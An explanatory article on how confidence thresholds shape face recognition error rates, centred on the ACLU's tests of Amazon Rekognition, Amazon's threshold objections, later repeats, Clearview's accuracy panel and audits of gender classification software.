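# Disputes over confidence thresholds in public demonstrations of AI failures

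## How a confidence threshold turns a score into a match

In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil rights organisation, announced that Amazon's face recognition service, Rekognition, had wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with police arrest photographs. Snow (2018), in *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*, offered this result as grounds for a moratorium on police use. Amazon answered that the ACLU had left the service at its default confidence threshold of 80%, when police should use 99%. Wood (2018) gave the 99% figure on Amazon's behalf in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*.

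A confidence threshold is the score above which a system, or the person using it, treats an answer as a match or a decision. Many kinds of recognition software have one. When Rekognition, from Amazon's cloud computing arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS), labels objects in photographs, its default threshold is 50 out of 100, according to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs*. Someone has to choose the threshold, and changing it can change how many errors the same software makes on the same pictures. So when a campaign group, a journalist or a researcher shows an AI system failing in public, the vendor can reply that the tester chose the wrong threshold, and sometimes the vendor is right. Working out when takes some arithmetic, much of which comes from biometrics, the automatic recognition of people by face, fingerprint or iris.

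### From two photographs to a score

Face recognition software finds the face in each picture, crops and straightens it, and converts it into a template, a list of numbers that represents the face. It then compares two templates to produce a similarity score. *PIC-Score* (Neto, Sequeira and colleagues, 2022) mentions cosine similarity as one way to make the comparison. This measures how closely two lists of numbers, drawn as arrows, point in the same direction. AWS's *Rekognition face matching*, a document on the uses and limits of the service, gives the score's scale as 0 to 100. British police systems use thresholds between 0 and 1, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office.

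Rekognition returns only a score. The customer decides whether that score counts as a match by setting a threshold, having a person look at the pictures, or both.

In a one-to-one comparison, the software checks a face against a single stored template, for example to confirm that a traveller at a gate is the person in the passport. In a one-to-many search, it compares the face with a reference database and returns everyone who scores above the threshold. *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002), a manual from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, calls these verification and identification, and specialists still use those terms. Police run a one-to-many search when they look for a suspect among arrest photographs, and the ACLU ran one too.

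### What a score of 80% means

A score of 80% does not mean an 80% chance that the two faces belong to the same person. Amazon's own pages make this mistake easy. The FAQ defines the confidence score on an object label as the probability that the label is correct. For faces, it uses the word "similarity" but describes the comparison as measuring the likelihood that two images show the same person. AWS's *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence* also describes the similarity score as a measure of how likely a match is, but states that even 99% similarity does not guarantee one.

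The score measures how alike two templates are, on a scale the developer built. The computer scientist Joshua Kroll told BuzzFeed News in 2018 that such scores are specific to the model behind them and inherently meaningless. "Meaningless" is a little strong, since a higher score within one system does make a true match more likely. But thresholds do not carry over from one product to another. Some British police cameras run at 0.6, and nobody can tell from that number alone whether they are stricter or laxer than Rekognition at 80%.

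To get from a score to a probability, one has to know how often pairs of photographs of the same person produce that score, how often pairs of different people produce it, and how common same-person pairs are among the comparisons in the first place. Neto and colleagues combine the three with Bayes' rule:

P(same person | s) = g(s) × π / [g(s) × π + f(s) × (1 − π)]

The score is s, g(s) and f(s) are its relative frequencies among same-person and different-person pairs, and π is the share of same-person pairs among all comparisons. Suppose same-person pairs produce a particular score 1,000 times as often as different-person pairs. In a laboratory test with equal numbers of both, a match at that score is right 99.9% of the time. In a search of 10,000 stored faces for someone who appears there once, π is only 1 in 10,000, and the probability that a match at that score is right drops to about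 9%. If the person is not in the database, that probability is zero at any score.

Neto and colleagues tested a simplified version, with π fixed at one half, on five face recognition systems and four sets of photographs. In nearly all cases, it tracked the true share of right answers much better than earlier methods did. A police force using it would have to replace the one half with a figure for its own searches, which the force might well not have.

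### Two errors and the trade between them

A false match links images of two different people, and a missed match is a failure to link two images of the same person. Raising the threshold removes some false matches, because fewer pairs of strangers score that high, but it adds missed matches, because some true pairs (an old photograph, a bad angle) now score too low. Lowering it does the reverse. Reducing both errors at once requires better software or better pictures.

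Suppose a tester scores a million pairs of photos of different people and 1,000 pairs of photos of the same person. A threshold of 80 might let through 20 false matches and miss 10 true ones. A threshold of 99 might let through only one false match but miss 150 true ones. Which setting is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. AWS suggests a score such as 95 for checking identities online, where impostors may try to pass as someone else, and one such as 80 for finding relatives in holiday videos. In software that sorts pictures into categories, a high threshold can also reduce coverage, the share of cases that get an answer.

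Patrick Grother, who ran face recognition tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), told GCN (2018), a magazine on government technology, that no single percentage can express accuracy. The international standard for such tests, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), requires anyone who reports the missed match rate of a one-to-one system to report the false match rate at the same threshold.

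Raising the threshold reduces false matches but can make the software miss correct ones, and public demonstrations often show only the first effect. The technology site Comparitech repeated the ACLU's test almost two years later in *Amazon face recognition falsely matches 105 US and UK politicians*, searching for 1,959 American and British politicians in four sets of 25,000 arrest photographs. At a threshold of 80%, the software falsely matched an average of 32 American and 73 British politicians. It still falsely matched twelve politicians at 90% or higher, and none at 95%. The database contained no photographs of the politicians, so the test could not show how many correct matches the software would miss at a higher threshold, a limit that the site acknowledged.

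### Searching a large database

A one-to-many search gives the software many chances to go wrong. Let p be the chance that a comparison of two different people produces a false match at the chosen threshold. The chance that it does not is 1 − p. If the person is absent from a database of N faces, and the comparisons are independent, all N of them come out right with probability (1 − p)^N. So:

chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − p)^N

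The false positive identification rate measures how often a search for someone who is not in the database returns at least one match.

If p, the chance that a single comparison produces a false match, is one in a million, about 1% of searches against 10,000 stored faces return a false match. With a million stored faces, about 63% do, even with the same software and threshold. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* also gives a shortcut, N × p, where N is the number of stored faces. The shortcut is accurate only when the product is small. It gives the same 1% for 10,000 faces but 100% for a million, so the larger database requires the full formula, 1 − (1 − p)^N.

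One in a million is an invented figure but not a fanciful one. AWS cites a test by the laboratory iBeta in which, at a threshold of 95, the share of different-person pairs that correctly scored below the threshold was at least 99.99988% in each of six demographic groups. That leaves at most about 1.2 false matches per million comparisons, an excellent result for checking a selfie against a passport. In a search of a million faces, the same rate would produce a false match about 70% of the time. The formula also runs backwards: the ACLU's 28 lawmakers out of 535, searched against 25,000 photographs, work out at roughly two false matches per million comparisons. (The photographs and the software version differed from iBeta's, so the two rates do not bear comparison.)

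A threshold that suits a small database can therefore be much too low for a large one. If the database grows a hundredfold, p has to fall about a hundredfold to keep the share of searches that return a false match steady. This requires a higher threshold, which causes more missed matches. Britain's Police National Database holds over 16.5 million facial records, according to POST. A test that uses only 25,000 records probably favors the vendor in this respect, because a smaller database produces fewer false matches at the same threshold.

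The formula is a model, so its result is only probable. NIST warns that a significant minority of search algorithms do not follow it, and that some of them keep the false positive rate level however large the database grows. ISO/IEC notes that those algorithms are likely to miss more matches, because lookalikes push the right person out of the results. Real comparisons are also not independent. False matches can be much more common between people born in the same country, so the make-up of a database matters as well as its size.

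### Counting the errors

In another invented example, a camera scans 100,000 passers-by and raises 50 alerts, 40 of which are wrong. The police can correctly say that the system falsely matched 0.04% of the people it scanned, while a critic can correctly say that 80% of its alerts were false. The first figure is a passer-by's risk of being falsely matched, and an officer can use the second to judge how far to trust an alert.

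Comparitech describes one such dispute in London. The Metropolitan Police divided errors by everyone scanned and claimed one mistake in every 1,000 cases, while researchers at the University of Essex divided them by the matches reported and found an error rate of 81%. The force's more recent error rates are much lower by both measures, but the two measures still give very different results. POST reports that 10 of 2,077 alerts were false in 2024–25, which is about 0.5% of alerts and 0.0003% of faces scanned.

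Comparitech sides with Essex, arguing that most people would judge accuracy by the matches a system reports. That measure is reasonable for an officer deciding whether to stop someone, but it depends on how many wanted people walk past. If none do, every alert is false, however good the software. Likewise, every match is false in a test that searches only for people who are not in the database, so the informative number is the share of searches that returned a match.

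A system can pass a test without an error and still have a true error rate above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the error rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three. Iyer (2015), in *Improving Biometric and Forensic Technology*, gives the example of 1,000 searches without a false match, after which the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. Supporting a claim of 0.1% or less takes at least 3,000 searches without a false match. The approximation is good from about 30 trials upwards. For ten trials, it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

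Comparitech found no false matches among 1,959 people at the 95% threshold, which puts the upper bound on the false match rate at about 0.15% per search. A police force that ran 10,000 such searches a year could still wrongly match some 15 people. The bound holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Comparing 535 faces with 25,000 photographs yields more than 13 million comparisons, but these provide less information than the same number of fresh pairs would because the same faces recur throughout. A larger test would also not make up for using politicians' portraits, which are sharp and front-facing, when stills from security cameras are often neither.

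### Whose setting, and which objection

The default setting is the one a product ships with. For Rekognition's face search it is 80%, which AWS's reference page for programmers, *SearchFacesByImage*, still listed in August 2026. The recommended setting is the one the vendor advises, and it can vary by use and over time. Amazon's spokesperson first said the company advised police to use at least 95%, and Wood then gave 99% in a post. Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) reported both figures. Gizmodo found that Amazon's documentation also allowed police to use a threshold below 99% where a larger set of candidates would help.

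The operational setting is the threshold that users actually apply, and outsiders may have trouble finding out what it is. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, at the time the only police customer of Rekognition known to the press, told Gizmodo that it neither set nor used a confidence threshold. *About-Face*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), describes how officers there saw a ranked list of the most similar faces, however low the scores. When a system always returns a fixed number of candidates, only the officer reading the list can reject one. Every search for someone who isn't in the database produces a wrong face, and ISO/IEC treats the false positive identification rate as meaningless for such a system.

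A vendor raises a settings objection when it says that a test used a threshold, version, interface or safeguard setting that does not represent the product. Amazon's spokesperson raised one by telling reporters that an 80% confidence threshold was acceptable for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals" but not for identifying people. Checking such an objection requires knowing which setting customers use and how often it produces false matches and missed matches.

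In a misuse objection, the vendor says that the tester used the product in a way that its rules forbid or that its real users would not. A carmaker might say this of someone who tricked a safety check to film the result. The relevant evidence is the product's rules and how its ordinary users use it. A vendor can raise both objections at once, as Amazon did when it said that 80% was the wrong threshold for police work and that it guided its police customers to choose a higher one.

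## The ACLU tests of Amazon Rekognition

For its July 2018 test, the ACLU used Rekognition as any paying customer could. It loaded 25,000 publicly available arrest photographs into the service and searched them for matches to public photographs of all 535 members of Congress. It left the confidence threshold at Amazon's default of 80%. The test cost $12.33.

The 28 falsely matched members were three senators and 25 representatives, and included Republicans and Democrats, men and women. Six belonged to the Congressional Black Caucus, among them the civil rights leader John Lewis. According to the ACLU, an independent expert verified the results. The ACLU chose its test subjects shrewdly, because it wanted a moratorium that Congress would have to enact. On the day of the announcement, five of the 28 wrote to Amazon, and two of them demanded a meeting with its chief executive, Jeff Bezos.

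### The error rate and the racial gap

If each of the 28 members matched one photograph, the rate was 28 / (535 × 25,000), or about 2.1 false matches per million comparisons. But the ACLU counted members, and one member could have matched several photographs. The formula for database searches allows for this. Setting 1 − (1 − p)^25,000 equal to 28/535 and solving for p, the chance of a false match in one comparison, gives:

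p = 1 − (1 − 28/535)^(1/25,000) ≈ 0.00000215

The software's error rate was about two in a million comparisons, so Amazon could have said that it was right in 99.9998% of them. The ACLU could have said that it was wrong in 5.2% of searches, which is the more useful figure because police officers run searches. That figure is imprecise, though. With 535 searches, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.6% to 7.5%.

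People of colour made up 20% of Congress but 39% of the false matches (11 of 28). Some journalists mistook this share of the errors for an error rate. Gizmodo's *Amazon Accidentally Makes Rock-Solid Case*, for example, gave 39% as the error rate for non-white members. Congress had about 107 members of colour, so their error rate was about 10% (11 in 107), compared with 4% (17 in 428) for white members.

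To see whether chance could explain the gap, suppose that race made no difference and that the 28 were a random draw from the 535. On average, 5.6 of them would then be people of colour. The probability of drawing 11 or more is:

P = Σ C(107, k) × C(428, 28 − k) / C(535, 28), for k from 11 to 28

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. The sum is about 1.3%, so chance is an unlikely explanation, though still a possible one because the result is based on 11 people. The calculation also assumes that the errors were independent, but they may not have been, because every search used the same 25,000 photographs.

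The calculation also does not show what caused the gap. Wood suggested that the ACLU's arrest photographs could have skewed the results. If the database held a disproportionate number of people of colour, members of colour had more potential lookalikes in it and could have drawn more false matches even from software that was equally accurate for every group. Gizmodo replied that American arrest databases have this skew anyway, because police disproportionately arrest darker-skinned people. Biometric Update's *Amazon dismisses ACLU criticism of its facial recognition technology* added that Wood offered no assurance that Amazon's customers would avoid the same problem.

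Wood's point about the cause is fair. The ACLU's figures don't show how much of the gap came from a flaw in the software and how much from the make-up of the database, and the ACLU did not publish the photographs that might have let others find out. But an innocent person whom the police wrongly match is no better off if the database caused the error. If police databases resemble the ACLU's, police searches could produce a similar gap.

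### Amazon's reply

Amazon did not deny that the software had made the 28 errors. GeekWire reported that Wood wrote of the 80% threshold, "we would expect to see false positives at this level of confidence". He compared the ACLU's conclusion to throwing away an oven because someone had set the wrong temperature and burned the pizza. He also thought it reasonable for the government to specify the threshold that police must use.

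Amazon's best evidence came from repeating the test with the threshold at 99%. It searched for the members of Congress in a collection of 850,000 faces, 34 times as many as the ACLU had used, and found no false matches. At the ACLU's rate of about two false matches per million comparisons, a search of that size would return at least one false match for about 84% of Congress, or some 450 members. The result is impressive, although 535 searches without an error are still consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.6% per search.

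However, Wood reported the rerun only at a 99% threshold. Because Amazon had changed both the threshold and the faces in the database, his result does not show how much of the improvement came from the threshold. A result for the same 850,000 faces at 80% would have shown this.

Grother of NIST agreed with Amazon about the setting, telling Route Fifty that users must always set the threshold appropriately and that he didn't think anybody would claim the ACLU had done so. But he did not endorse 99% for all police work. He said that investigators who have time to look through the results can set the threshold at practically zero and take a ranked list of candidates. He gave the example of the 2018 shooting at the Capital Gazette newspaper in Maryland. The suspect would not give his name, and officials identified him by running his photograph through the state's database. Grother considered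 a high threshold necessary when a force runs an enormous number of searches or has few people to check the results.

Amazon also argued that people check the matches. According to Wood, police almost exclusively used Rekognition to narrow the field of possible matches, and they should treat a match as one input among others. He cited NIST research in which human experts and algorithms working together made the most accurate judgements. This is a serious objection to treating the 28 matches as 28 wrongful investigations, because the ACLU reported the software's output and did not test what an officer would do with it. But the protection human review provides depends on who does it, and the research Wood cited involved experts.

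His complaint that the ACLU had not published its data also has some merit. Comparitech had to find other arrest photographs when it later wanted to repeat the test. The most useful missing data were the similarity scores, which Rekognition returns with every match. The ACLU could have listed the scores of its 28 false matches without paying for another search, and readers could then have seen how many would remain at 95% or 99%. Route Fifty reported that the ACLU did not respond when asked whether it planned to retest at a higher threshold.

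### The ACLU's answer and the Oregon sheriff's office

The ACLU replied that Amazon itself had chosen the 80% threshold. Snow said customers were never asked what they wanted Rekognition for, and all got the same default. Amazon's website also showed an 80% threshold in an example called "Face-Based User Verification". It embarrassed Amazon, whose spokesperson had just said that 80% was not appropriate for identifying people with reasonable certainty. The example is weaker as an argument about police searches, because verification makes only one comparison, while each of the ACLU's searches made 25,000.

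The next day the ACLU (2018) pointed out that Amazon had gone from a threshold of 80% to 95% to 99% within 48 hours. According to The CCTV User Group (2018), Wood wrote that Amazon's documentation already recommended 99%, so it is odd that the spokesperson had given a lower figure the day before. A police force that followed the spokesperson's advice of "95% or higher" could have chosen a threshold below 99%, although the two statements do not strictly contradict each other.

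The ACLU had a better example in a June 2017 post on Amazon's own blog. In *Using Amazon Rekognition to Identify Persons of Interest for Law Enforcement*, Adzima (2017), a systems analyst at the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, described how the office had loaded 300,000 jail photographs into Rekognition. The ACLU stressed that the post taught readers to search arrest photographs, as the ACLU had done in its own test, and to use a threshold of 85%.

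The 85% figure comes from Adzima's sample code for a mobile app, which sets the threshold to 0.85. According to the current AWS reference page, this setting runs from 0 to 100, so 0.85 is less than 1% and would filter out almost nothing. Adzima's code for the web version sets no threshold, in which case AWS now applies 80%. If the scale and the default were the same in 2017, and the office ran the code as published, its deputies searched either at 80%, the ACLU's setting, or with practically no threshold. The ACLU's reading of 85% would then have overstated the threshold, in Amazon's favor.

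In early 2019, Gizmodo's *Defense of Amazon’s Face Recognition Tool Undermined* reported the office's statement that it neither set nor used a threshold, which is consistent with this account. An anonymous source told Gizmodo that the office used the software in cases ranging from theft to homicide, so it was not keeping low thresholds for special cases such as missing persons. The office added that it had always regarded the results as leads, not matches, and that its policy barred investigators from taking enforcement action on a lead alone.

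Amazon's recommended 99% threshold would have hidden some correct leads from the police. In one of Adzima's cases, a self-checkout camera took a good picture of a man who walked out of a hardware store with a basket of expensive goods. Rekognition returned four faces with more than 80% similarity. Staff recognised one of them, and a detective then found a Facebook photograph of that man in the same hoodie. In another case, a poor image from a surveillance camera produced a result above 95%. One of the office's slides showed a correct match at 96.03%, which a 99% threshold would have hidden, perhaps along with others. These examples don't show how often the threshold would hide correct matches.

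Adzima also described a small blind test. A detective sent 20 photographs of people whose identity he knew, and staff who did not know them picked the best match from Rekognition's results. They were right in 15 of the 20 cases (75%). Adzima did not say whether the other five produced a wrong name or no name, or whether all 20 people were in the database. With so few photographs, the true failure rate could be between about 9% and 49%. Still, the test gives little reason to expect that a human reviewer will correct Rekognition's mistakes. Gizmodo reported that Amazon gave the investigators no direct training.

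The sheriff's database, with 300,000 photographs, was also 12 times the size of the ACLU's. At the ACLU's rate of false matches, about 48% of searches for someone not in the database would return at least one wrong face above 80% confidence. This is only a rough estimate, because photographs of suspects differ from portraits of politicians, but it suggests that an investigator there would often have had to reject a plausible but wrong match.

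Amazon told Gizmodo that it had worked with the sheriff's office on best practices, including the proper use of confidence levels, and that police who used a threshold below 99% were not using the product irresponsibly. According to POGO, Wood defended the office by saying people reviewed every lead, and another spokesperson said the police were "willing to trade a lower confidence level for more leads". Amazon then published guidelines that recommended a 99% threshold whenever police use face recognition for identification or in a way that could threaten civil liberties.

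These positions are consistent if a low threshold is acceptable for generating leads and a high one is necessary when officers act on a match with little further checking. Grother gave much the same advice. But Amazon could not then dismiss the ACLU's test merely because it used a threshold below 99%, since the only police customer known to the press worked below that level with the company's approval. The objection to the ACLU's settings fails as a claim about how police used Rekognition, but it is a valid reply to anyone who cites the 28 false matches as the error rate at 99%, or who assumes that officers would have accepted all of them.

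### The repeats of 2019 and 2020

The ACLU repeated the test on California's legislators in August 2019. ACLU of Northern California's *Facial Recognition Technology Falsely Identifies 26 California Legislators with Mugshots* reported that Rekognition falsely matched 26 of the 120 legislators when comparing them with 25,000 arrest photographs. More than half of the 26 were people of colour. An expert from the University of California, Berkeley, verified the results. The ACLU was supporting a bill to ban face recognition in police body cameras, and the bill's main sponsor, Phil Ting, was among the 26.

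Matt Cagle, an ACLU lawyer, said openly that the test again used the default 80% threshold. An Amazon spokeswoman accused the ACLU of "knowingly misusing and misrepresenting Amazon Rekognition to make headlines", according to Route Fifty's *Facial Recognition Software Incorrectly Flags 26 State Lawmakers as Criminals, ACLU Says* (2019). The charge of misuse is weak, since Amazon shipped the product with this setting and had defended a sheriff's office that set no threshold. But the ACLU had known about the 99% recommendation for a year and could have reported how many of the 26 matches remained at that threshold. By choosing not to, it left Amazon with an easy reply.

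Later in 2019, the ACLU of Massachusetts searched 20,000 arrest photographs for 188 professional athletes from four New England teams. Rekognition falsely matched 27 of them, including Duron Harmon of the New England Patriots, who joined the campaign for a state moratorium. An independent computer scientist verified the results. The ACLU of Massachusetts did not state the threshold in its announcement.

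Comparitech's 2020 test of 1,959 American and British politicians was the only repeat to report results at several thresholds. The table compares all of these tests at the default setting, using the same formula as before for the rate per comparison.

| Test | People searched for | Arrest photographs | People falsely matched | Share of searches | False matches per million comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
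| US Congress, 2018 | 535 | 25,000 | 28 | 5.2% | 2.2 |
| California legislature, 2019 | 120 | 25,000 | 26 | 21.7% | 9.8 |
| New England athletes, 2019 (threshold not stated) | 188 | 20,000 | 27 | 14.4% | 7.8 |
| US politicians, 2020 | 530 | 25,000 (average of four sets) | 32 | 6.0% | 2.5 |
| UK politicians, 2020 | 1,429 | 25,000 (average of four sets) | 73 | 5.1% | 2.1 |

The Californian rate is more than four times the rate for Congress, a difference far too large to be chance. Different arrest photographs may not explain it, because the ACLU appears to have used the same database both times, according to Biometric Update's *ACLU calls out Amazon biometrics in fight to ban facial recognition*. Amazon may have changed the software between the tests, or the legislators' portraits may have differed in a way that affected the results. The athletes were probably closer in age to the people in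 the arrest photographs than members of Congress are, which could have produced more lookalikes. There is no evidence for any of these explanations. But the same 80% threshold gave error rates from about 5% to 22% in databases of the same size, so setting a threshold, whether 80% or 99%, does not guarantee a particular error rate.

Comparitech's page gives the American error rate as 13%, but 32 of 530 is 6%. Comparitech compared the wrong figure with the British rate of 5% and suggested that British politicians might look substantially different to Rekognition. The actual gap, between 6.0% and 5.1%, could easily be due to chance. Comparitech also concluded that the software had not improved, and had even got worse, because it made 32 false matches in 2020 and 28 in the ACLU's 2018 test. That difference could easily be due to chance too, and the two tests used different photographs.

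The results at higher thresholds are more valuable. Comparitech found no false matches at 95% or above, which is independent evidence for Amazon's main claim. A police force that searched a database of 25,000 clear photographs at a 95% threshold would rarely get a false match for someone who was not in it. The ACLU could have published a similar comparison in 2018.

The racial gap persisted at higher thresholds until the errors themselves disappeared. Six of the 12 politicians whom Rekognition falsely matched at 90% or higher were not white, although Comparitech put non-white members at about a fifth of Congress and a tenth of the British parliament. Chance would produce six or more non-white politicians about 2% of the time if all 12 were American, and about 0.2% of the time if they were drawn at random from the whole group of 1,959. The sample is small, but the disparity is in the same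 direction as the one the ACLU found.

### Missed matches and Clearview's version of the test

None of these tests could measure missed matches, because the ACLU, like Comparitech, searched only for people who were not in the database. Software that never returned a match would have scored perfectly. In such a test a higher threshold can only improve the result, so 99% looks better than 80% even if it makes the product useless to the police.

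Amazon's rerun has the same limitation as the ACLU's test. Wood reported no false matches at a 99% threshold, but not how often Rekognition would have found a member of Congress whose photograph was in the collection. To measure that, a tester would have to add different photographs of some of the same people to the collection. Comparitech considered this beyond the scope of its test because it wanted to recreate the ACLU's.

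In *Accuracy Test Report*, Lippman, Cassimatis and Renn (2019) declared the face search engine that Clearview AI sells to police 100% accurate, after a test that they said used the ACLU's basic methodology. The three were a former chief judge of New York, an artificial intelligence researcher and an urban policy analyst. They searched Clearview's database of 2.8 billion images from the internet for 834 legislators from Congress, California and Texas. Clearview fixed the threshold at 99.6%, and users could not change it. The panel judged whether the two highest-ranked results for each legislator showed the right person, and found no errors.

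In *Hey Clearview, Your Misleading PR Campaign*, the ACLU objected that the legislators were in the database this time, so the panel had not tested what happens when police search for someone who is absent, which was all the ACLU had tested. The objection is sound, because politicians have many photographs online, and these could easily fill the top two places and push any false matches further down the list, where the panel did not look. The panel's result is good evidence that Clearview can find well-photographed people from a clear portrait. With 834 searches and no failures, the true failure rate for such people is probably below 0.4%.

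The size of the database, which Clearview presented as making the test harder, raises the risk of false matches when the person searched for is not in it. By the simple formula, even one false match per billion comparisons would produce an average of almost three wrong faces in each search of 2.8 billion images. Clearview's false match rate may be lower, but the panel's test could not show that.

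Haskins and Mac reported for BuzzFeed News that none of the panel appeared to have expertise in face recognition. They also quoted Liz O'Sullivan of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a privacy group, who said that the ACLU's study was effective at showing a product's deficiencies but not sufficient for assessing its accuracy. The study's 28 false matches prove that false matches happen at that setting, but a test that finds none among a few hundred politicians proves much less about how a product will perform for the police. Clearview removed the ACLU's name from its website in January 2020, after the ACLU complained, but continued to cite the panel.

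According to the panel's report, a search for a Texas legislator correctly returned arrest photographs, because the police had arrested that person. This also matters for the ACLU's tests, since anyone who counts every match between a politician and an arrest photograph as false first has to check whether any of the politicians had been arrested.

### Amazon's halt on police use

From the start, the ACLU was concerned about how police would use face recognition, as well as its accuracy. "Changing the matching threshold doesn't change the danger," Snow said in his first reply to Amazon, adding that it could make the danger worse. Police could use face recognition to follow protesters or immigrants, and more accurate software would be better at this. This argument doesn't depend on error rates, so better results at a 99% threshold don't weaken it. In 2019, California blocked face recognition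 in police body cameras.

In June 2020, Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition's face comparison for one year, saying it hoped to give Congress time to write rules (Fortune, 2020). IBM had announced days earlier that it would stop selling face recognition. The suspension came during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, a Black man. Amazon extended it until further notice in May 2021 (Reuters, *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software*, 2021). In explaining the suspension, Amazon conceded nothing about the 80% threshold.

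The moratorium was still in AWS's service terms in May 2026. The terms bar police departments from using face comparison in criminal investigations, but let them use it to help identify or locate missing persons. Police may also use Rekognition's other features. In 2024, after the US Department of Justice disclosed that the FBI was using Rekognition, Amazon told Computer Weekly that nothing in the disclosure showed a breach, since many of the service's features do not involve faces. A former employee, Charles Forrest, alleged in a British lawsuit that Amazon had sold the face recognition service to UK police despite the moratorium. Amazon maintains that it has complied with the moratorium, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*.

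The terms also contain rules for law enforcement agencies that use face comparison in criminal investigations. A trained person must independently examine the evidence before anyone takes action that could affect a person's civil liberties, and the agency must tell the public how it uses the technology. These rules make Amazon's advice about human review a condition of use. They set no minimum threshold, so Amazon's advice about the threshold remains optional, and the default for a face search is still 80%.

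## Audits of gender classification software and the scores they left out

In January 2019, six months after the ACLU's Congress test, Amazon raised the threshold objection again, this time against academics who had tested a different Rekognition feature, which labels faces as male or female. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reported that the feature mislabeled 31.4% of darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men.

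Gender classification software takes a single picture of a face and returns a label, often with a confidence score, without comparing the face with any other. The auditors counted every label, whatever its score, and much of the dispute was about whether they should have.

### The parliamentarians' portraits

The study followed up *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), an audit of similar features from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had a personal reason to look into the subject. She told Congress in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019) that face analysis software had failed to detect her face until she put on a white mask.

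Lighter-skinned people made up 80% and 86% of two existing sets of test photographs, so good average results could hide poor results for darker-skinned people. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. A dermatologist sorted the faces by the Fitzpatrick scale, a set of six skin types that helps doctors judge the risk of skin cancer. The auditors called the three lightest types "lighter" and the other three "darker". They then divided the faces by both skin type and gender into four groups: about 271 darker-skinned women, 318 darker-skinned men, 296 lighter-skinned women and 385 lighter-skinned men.

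The portraits were an easy test because people faced the camera in decent light, but all three products still did worst on darker-skinned women. The error rate for those with the darkest skin reached 46.8%, little better than chance, according to the World Economic Forum's *AI facial recognition works better for white skin* (2018).

Raji and Buolamwini ran the portraits again on 21 August 2018, adding Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos. The three original companies had received the first results before publication, and all three had since released new versions of their software.

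| Software | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Error on lighter-skinned men, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |

Amazon's software had an average error rate of only 8.7% because most of its errors fell on one group. It mislabelled about 85 of the 271 darker-skinned women, which accounted for roughly three-quarters of its mistakes. The gap is too large for chance to explain. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate on darker-skinned women is about 26% to 37%. The software made no errors on the 385 lighter-skinned men, which puts the upper bound on their error rate at about 0.8%.

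Bad photographs can't explain much of it either. The African portraits varied more in pose and lighting than the European ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru also looked at South Africa's parliament alone, where the portraits were consistent and the range of skin types was wide. In 2017, Microsoft's software mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in that parliament and nobody else. A year later, its new version correctly classified nearly all of the darker-skinned women in the full set from the same portraits.

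The auditors counted the label with the higher score as the software's answer, however small the margin. If the two scores add up to 100%, this amounts to a threshold of 50%, and labeling a woman male with 51% confidence counts as the same error as labeling her male with 99.9% confidence.

Two of the three products in the first audit, those from Microsoft and Face++, returned a label without a confidence score, so neither the auditors nor customers could set a threshold. Buolamwini and Gebru criticised the companies for this because the choice of threshold affects who gets misclassified. Face++ mislabelled 21.3% of women and 0.7% of men, and a threshold that favoured "male" less would probably have shifted some of the errors from women to men. IBM provided scores, as did Amazon and Kairos in the follow-up audit.

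### IBM's 3.46% and the people without an answer

IBM tested its new version on its own imitation of the parliamentarians' portraits and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini found 16.97%. When they looked into the difference, they found that IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score above 99%.

A result like IBM's needs a second number beside it, the coverage at the same threshold:

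coverage = answers kept / all cases

error rate = wrong answers kept / answers kept

Discarding low-confidence answers usually reduces the error rate, because wrong answers tend to have lower scores. But it leaves some people without an answer, and those people drop out of the error rate. In the following invented example, the software labels 1,000 people in each of two groups.

| | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
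|---|---|---|
| Wrong when every answer counts | 170 of 1,000 (17%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Answers scoring above 99% | 700 | 980 |
| Wrong among those answers | 24 of 700 (3.4%) | 3 of 980 (0.3%) |
| People left without an answer | 300 (30%) | 20 (2%) |

The threshold cuts the women's error rate from 17% to 3.4% by discarding 146 wrong labels and 154 right ones for every 1,000 women. With the threshold, 324 of every 1,000 women get a wrong answer or none, compared with 23 of every 1,000 men. A company could truthfully advertise the 3.4% even though its product failed for a third of darker-skinned women.

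Raji and Buolamwini do not say how many people IBM's threshold left out, but their own figure sets a minimum if the two tests were otherwise alike. Let c be the coverage for darker-skinned women. Right answers above the threshold make up 96.54% of c, and they cannot exceed the 83.03% of women whom the software labelled correctly in the first place:

0.9654 × c ≤ 0.8303, so c ≤ 0.86

If the threshold alone explained the gap between the 3.46% and 16.97% error rates, it would have left at least 14% of darker-skinned women without an answer. That minimum assumes the threshold removed only wrong labels, so the true share would almost certainly have been higher. But IBM used different photographs, which may have been easier to classify, and in that case the threshold would explain less of the gap.

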